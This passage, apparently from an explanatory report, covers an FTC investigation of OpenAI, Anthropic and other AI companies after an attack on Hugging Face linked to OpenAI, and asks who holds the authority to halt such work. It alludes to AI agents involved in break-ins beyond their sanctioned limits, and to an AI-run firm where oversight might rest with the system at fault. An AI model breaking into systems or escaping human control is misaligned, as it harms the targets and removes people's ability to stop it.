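On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, so the break-ins may not have prompted it. The commission can demand documents and sue companies, which could reveal a good deal about how they supervise their agents. But its cases can take years, as the one against Meta did.

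The fastest and strongest measures thus came from people inside OpenAI who had the authority to stop its work. In an AI-run firm, that authority might belong to the same kind of system that caused the trouble, or to owners who knew little about what it was doing.
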